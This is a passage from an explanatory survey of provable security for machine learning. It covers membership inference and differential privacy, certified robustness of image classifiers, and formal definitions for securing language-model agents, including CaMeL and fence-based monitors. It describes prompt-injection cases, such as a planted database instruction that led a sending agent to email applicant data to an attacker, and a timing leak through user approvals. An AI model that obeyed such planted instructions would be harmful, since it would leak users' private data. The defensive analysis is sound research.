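The two parties are a challenger and an adversary. The challenger runs the system by fixed rules and gives the adversary whatever the threat model allows, such as the finished model or a number of queries. The adversary then submits a guess or an input, and a winning condition determines the result. Since an adversary can sometimes win by luck, cryptographers measure its advantage, which is how far it beats a baseline. If G is the success rate of somebody who never touches the system, one common definition is

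advantage = (success rate − G) / (1 − G)

Suppose 90% of the patients in a database are non-smokers. Anyone can guess a patient's status correctly 90% of the time by always answering "non-smoker". An attacker who uses the model and is right 92% of the time has an advantage of 20%.

A security proof shows that no adversary in the class has an advantage above some bound. The class can include every algorithm that runs in a reasonable time, or every algorithm regardless of running time. In the two-filter game, the 35% limit covered only attacks A and B, and it failed when attack C was discovered. A new algorithm can't break a cryptographic bound this way, though an attacker can still break it by doing something the rules of the game don't allow.

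The challenger in such a game doesn't choose a strategy, so there is no equilibrium to find. Unlike the theorem about Self-RedTeam, a cryptographic bound holds for attackers with any motive, and even if the model's training never converged, provided the training program followed the steps the proof assumes.

### Telling whether a record was in the training data

If a developer trains a model on the records of patients with an infectious disease, anyone who can tell that a person's record was in the training data learns that the person was infected. This attack is membership inference. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, catalogue the games that researchers have used to define it and related privacy attacks. The basic version has four steps:

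1. The challenger draws a training set at random from a population and flips a coin.
2. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set. On tails, it draws a fresh record from the population.
3. The challenger trains a model and gives the adversary the model and the record.
4. The adversary guesses how the coin landed.

A blind guess is right half the time, so the advantage is twice the success rate minus 1.

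Small changes to these rules can make the result meaningless. For example, some researchers exclude the training records when they draw the fresh record in step 2. Suppose that half of the population is copies of one common record and the other records are all rare. The common record is then almost certainly in the training set, so it almost never appears on tails. An adversary who answers "member" for the common record and "not a member" for all others is right about 75% of the time, an advantage of 50%, without looking at the model. Salem and colleagues use this example to show that an adversary can have an advantage in such a game even when the model has leaked nothing.

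The result also depends on how the record is chosen. If the challenger draws it at random, the game measures the risk to an average person, which may be much lower than the risk to someone with an unusual record. In the strictest version, the adversary chooses every training record except one and names two candidates for the last. The challenger adds one of them to the set and trains the model, and the adversary guesses which one was added. A proven limit on the adversary's success in this game also protects people with unusual records.

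Differential privacy provides such a limit. The training program usually caps the influence of each record and adds random noise, so that no single record can change the outcome much. Take two training sets that differ in one record, and any set A of possible models. Training is differentially private if

Pr[the first training set gives a model in A] ≤ e^ε × Pr[the second gives a model in A] + δ

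The number ε is the privacy budget that the privacy regulator limited in the simulations by Yaghini and colleagues, and δ is a small allowance for rare exceptions. Now let A contain all the models that would lead a given attacker to answer "member". If the record was in the training data, the attacker answers "member" with a probability equal to the true-positive rate. If not, that probability is the false-positive rate. The definition therefore implies

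true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

This argument doesn't depend on any facts about the attacker. The table shows the limits when δ is negligible. Its last column gives the highest share of correct guesses when half of the records are members.

| ε | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives | Highest true-positive rate at 0.01% false positives | Highest share of correct guesses |
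|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.011% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.027% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.2% | 95.3% |
| 8 | no useful limit | 30% | 99.97% |

With ε at 8 and 1% false positives, the formula gives a limit of 2,981%, which rules nothing out. A budget of 8 restricts only attackers who accept very few false positives. Such attackers still matter because, as Salem and colleagues note in citing Nicholas Carlini and others, an attack can be right only about half the time overall and still reliably identify a few people. A developer should therefore check the limit at low false-positive rates as well as the average.

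When ε is 1, seeing the model multiplies the odds that a person was in the training data by at most 2.7. If one candidate in a hundred was in the data, then on average at most about 2.7% of the people the attacker flags will have been in it.

The same inequality can expose a faulty implementation. Suppose a developer claims a budget of 1, and a test attacker reaches a true-positive rate of 10% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Unless that result was luck, the real budget is at least ln 10, or about 2.3, so either the developer's program contains a mistake or it violates an assumption of the proof.

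Even a correct differential privacy proof doesn't cover every leak. It limits the effect of one record, but a patient with ten hospital visits may have ten records. The factor e^ε then grows to e^(10ε), about 22,000 for ε = 1, so the developer has to treat all of a person's records as a single unit from the start. Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts about the whole group, such as the share of patients who came from one clinic, or protect copies of the data outside the model, such as those in a log file.

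Villa and colleagues argue that this kind of privacy conflicts with usefulness, because a classifier that learns nothing from any single picture can't learn to tell cats from dogs. The conflict gets stronger as the advantage allowed to the attacker gets smaller. Suppose a million pictures go into training and the attacker's advantage for each is at most one in a billion, as cryptographers might require. Swapping the labels of all the pictures, one at a time, would then change the probability of any behaviour by at most one in a thousand. The classifier would behave almost identically whether or not its training labels were right, so it would be useless. When ε is 1, the advantage can be as high as 46%, and this argument no longer rules out a useful model.

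### Certifying an image classifier with noise

Min-max training provides no proof of robustness, because its search for damaging changes may miss the worst one. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote of an ordinary classifier's answers on many noisy copies of an image, does provide one. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, the outcome of the vote can't change for any alteration of the image with a length below

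R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p of at least 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, which run from 0 to 1.

The formula comes from the case where the classifier changes its answer at a flat boundary. If 90% of the noisy copies stay on the correct side, the image lies 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, a distance of 0.64. An attacker who moves the image towards the boundary by less than that still leaves more than half of the copies on the correct side. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that no boundary shape is worse for the defender than a flat one. The certificate therefore holds for any underlying classifier and, as *RRISE* (2026) puts it, for any alteration within the radius, whatever its source.

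The defender can estimate p only by sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tight estimate typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the classifier for each image. At 99.9% confidence, a unanimous vote of 100 copies shows only that p is above 93.3%, which certifies a radius of 0.75 when σ is 0.5. A unanimous vote of 10,000 copies certifies a radius of 1.6. According to *RRISE*, certifying ImageNet's 50,000 test images takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per image.

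Lin and colleagues replace most of these runs with a calculation and report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. The calculation treats part of the network as linear for small changes and approximates the distribution of its outputs. Their confidence interval covers the error from sampling that approximate distribution, so a developer would also need a limit on the error of the approximation itself before relying on the certificate.

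A different method avoids sampling. A network has a Lipschitz constant L if changing its input by some distance never changes its output by more than L times that distance. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build networks with a known L of 1. No alteration smaller than the gap between the two highest scores, divided by √2, can then change the winning label. If the scores are 2.0 and 1.0, the certified radius is 0.71. The network runs only once, and the certificate is exact.

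The standard measure of such methods is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. The smoothing results below come from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025), whose method cleans up each noisy copy with an image-generating model before classifying it. The Lipschitz results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Both papers reported record results for their kind of method.

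| Images | Method | Radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Smoothing | 0.5 | 79% | 74% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing | 1.0 | 79% | 64% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing | 3.0 | 68% | 29% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing | 0.5 | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing | 1.0 | 75.2% | 46.6% |
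| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so their 64% has a margin of error of about nine points, but smoothing is still clearly ahead on ImageNet at a radius of 1. It also works with any classifier, while the Lipschitz method requires a special network. The attention layers in today's language models have no Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no Lipschitz-bounded transformer (the type of network that uses these layers) certified at comparable radii.

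These radii are small. An ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 colour values. An attacker who changes all of them equally and stays within a length of 0.64 can move each by only 0.4 on the scale of 0 to 255. The leaderboard for robust ImageNet networks lets attackers change every value by up to 4, which amounts to a length of about 6. None of the certificates in the table covers changes that large, so we can't compare certified accuracy with the 62% that the best network on the leaderboard achieves. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) has the same mismatch, because it measures its attacks by the largest single change and its certificates by total length. It describes the comparison as a consistency check, not as a proof that the certificate covers the attacks. Rotating an image or putting a sticker on a road sign can also exceed any of these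 radii and leave a picture that a person can still easily recognise.

Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate shows an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that confidently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign will give the same wrong answer throughout the certified region. A certificate can still be useful while the system is running. Suppose the defender receives an image that an attacker may have altered by a distance of up to 0.5, and certifies the classifier's answer within a radius of 0.64. The unaltered image must lie within that radius, so the classifier would have given it the same label. The defender can accept that answer and send images with certified radii below 0.5 to a person.

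### A security game for agents

The size of a change to an image can be measured, but there is no similar measure for a planted email. Villa and colleagues therefore define security for language models and agents by the result. They describe a system as two procedures, one that learns a model from data and one that turns a prompt and its context into a result. A condition φ determines whether the result is valid, meaning correct, useful and harmless. Their game can grant or deny the attacker each of four powers: seeing the model, tampering with the training data, adding to the context, and querying the finished model. The attacker wins if the result violates φ. Another rule excludes trivial wins, such as training a model on the claim that elephants can fly and then asking it about elephants.

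The definition also includes a requirement for days without attacks. A system is p-complete if its results are valid with probability at least p when nobody interferes. The attacker's advantage is then

advantage = Pr[the attacker wins] − (1 − p)

If a system is 95% complete and an attacker makes it fail 12% of the time, the advantage is 7 points.

With this baseline, a system that always fails on even one prompt counts as perfectly secure under the definition. Completeness has to hold for prompts from any efficient algorithm, including one that always produces that prompt, so p is zero and the baseline failure rate is 100%. No attacker can then have a positive advantage. Every large language model probably fails on some prompt, so a developer who wants a meaningful figure has to restrict the prompts to a stated range of tasks and report p alongside the advantage.

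Villa and colleagues also prove a theorem about building a system from two parts. One part proposes results and is responsible for a property such as helpfulness. The other reviews each proposal for harm and replaces a rejected one with an empty result. If each part is complete and secure for its own half of φ, the combined system is complete and secure for all of φ. This supports the common practice of putting a checker behind a model, and it lets researchers study the two parts separately. But if the first part makes helpful proposals that are all harmful, the reviewer correctly rejects every one and the user gets only an empty result. The theorem can hold in this case only if φ counts an empty result as valid, and then a system that refuses everything could also satisfy φ.

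A larger obstacle is that nobody can write φ as a program. Villa and colleagues acknowledge this, explaining that usefulness and harm depend on the user and the society. The theorem assumes a secure reviewer, but no one has proved that any language model is one. Villa and colleagues also accept that the reviewer may have to be about as complex as the model it checks. Their game defines precisely what a proof would have to show, but it does not yet give a bound for any existing agent.

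### Keeping planted text out of the plan

Researchers can prove more if they replace φ with a condition that a program can check. CaMeL, a design for agents from 2025, guarantees that text from outside can't add steps to what the agent does. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its three parts:

- A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short Python program that lists the steps.
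- A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but can't use any tools.
- An ordinary program runs the steps, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks it against security rules before each use of a tool.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email to be sent to Julie. The planning model writes three steps: fetch the email, have the quarantined model summarise it, and send the summary to Julie. If the email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the planning model never receives it and the quarantined model can't send anything, however persuasive the instruction is.

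The attacker can still influence the data. A planted instruction can make the summary false, and no program can check whether a summary is fair. If the plan is to reply to whatever address the email gives, the attacker can supply the address. The security rules exist for such cases, and one might forbid sending private data to anyone not permitted to read it, but a person has to write each rule. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python is a poor language for proofs of this kind, because its flexible types and error handling make it hard to establish in advance where information can flow.

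The guarantee also does not carry over to agents that work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, in which a coordinator asked one agent to read a database of job applicants and another to send a summary to Julie. They planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator correctly treated the database text as untrusted, but then pasted the summary into its request to the sending agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the data to the attacker. They also prove that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, no system of several such agents is secure as a whole if any tool returns untrusted text.

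The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a benchmark of tasks with planted attacks, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. There is an attack that defeats separate protection, but a developer who had seen only the 0.2% might have concluded that such protection was good enough. Another test used an attack that separate protection should stop. All five attempts failed, and the system still answered every harmless query correctly. Five failures alone would not rule out a success rate as high as 45%, so most of the assurance comes from the argument about the design.

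Multi-CaMeL agents completed fewer tasks than unprotected ones. The loss tended to be smaller with more capable language models, and was modest with the strongest of the five tested. The researchers ran all these tests without security rules for data, so the attack figures measure how well the design protects the plan, and stricter rules could reduce task completion further.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

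Many agents have to disclose information to be useful, which makes a leak hard to define. A calendar assistant that answers meeting requests from strangers tells them when its user is free. A rule that outsiders may learn nothing private would forbid this. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if planted instructions reveal nothing that an attacker couldn't also have learned from the reference agent. Learning when the user is free through an injection is therefore not a leak, since an ordinary meeting request would have revealed it, but obtaining a password reset code is, because the reference agent would not have disclosed it.

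Suppose an agent looks up an account number, reads an email and shows the user a summary. An instruction planted in the email could make the agent fetch a web address that contains the account number. The monitor can guard against this with a fence, a rule that withdraws tools. Dongol's main theorem is that the attacker gains nothing if, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, the fence permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. The theorem holds for every plan and every way the language model might misread text as an instruction. A proof-checking program has verified it, along with verdicts on 25 small example agents.

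The timing of the fence matters because an injected message can go out if the agent reads the email and then a secret before withdrawing the sending tool. A fence also limits what the assistant can do, since it can't reply to an email if reading it removes the sending tool. Relative security doesn't measure this loss because the reference agent loses the tool too. A monitor that blocks everything is perfectly secure by this definition, so the developer has to measure completed tasks separately.

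Asking the user for approval is an alternative, but if the user approves the use of the sending tool, an injected message can use up that approval before the real reply goes out. If the user approves the exact text, the injected message gets through only when the private data it carries is identical to the approved reply. The attacker receives the same single message either way, but it arrives one step earlier when the two match, so an attacker who can time messages learns whether they match. Dongol proves that this agent is secure against attackers who see only the messages and insecure against those who also see when each step happens.

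The fence theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the model doesn't decide when to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's replies. Dongol also leaves out several threats:

- injections that do damage without leaking anything, such as deleting files
- side channels outside the model of the agent
- systems of several agents
- tools such as a search engine run by the attacker, who could read the query and choose the answer
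- agents that decide on each step as they go, since they have no fixed plan to compare with

The last exclusion is a serious limit because many current agents work that way. The theorem also takes the plan as given. If the planner misunderstands the user and sends the summary to the whole company, the reference agent does the same, so this isn't a leak under the definition.
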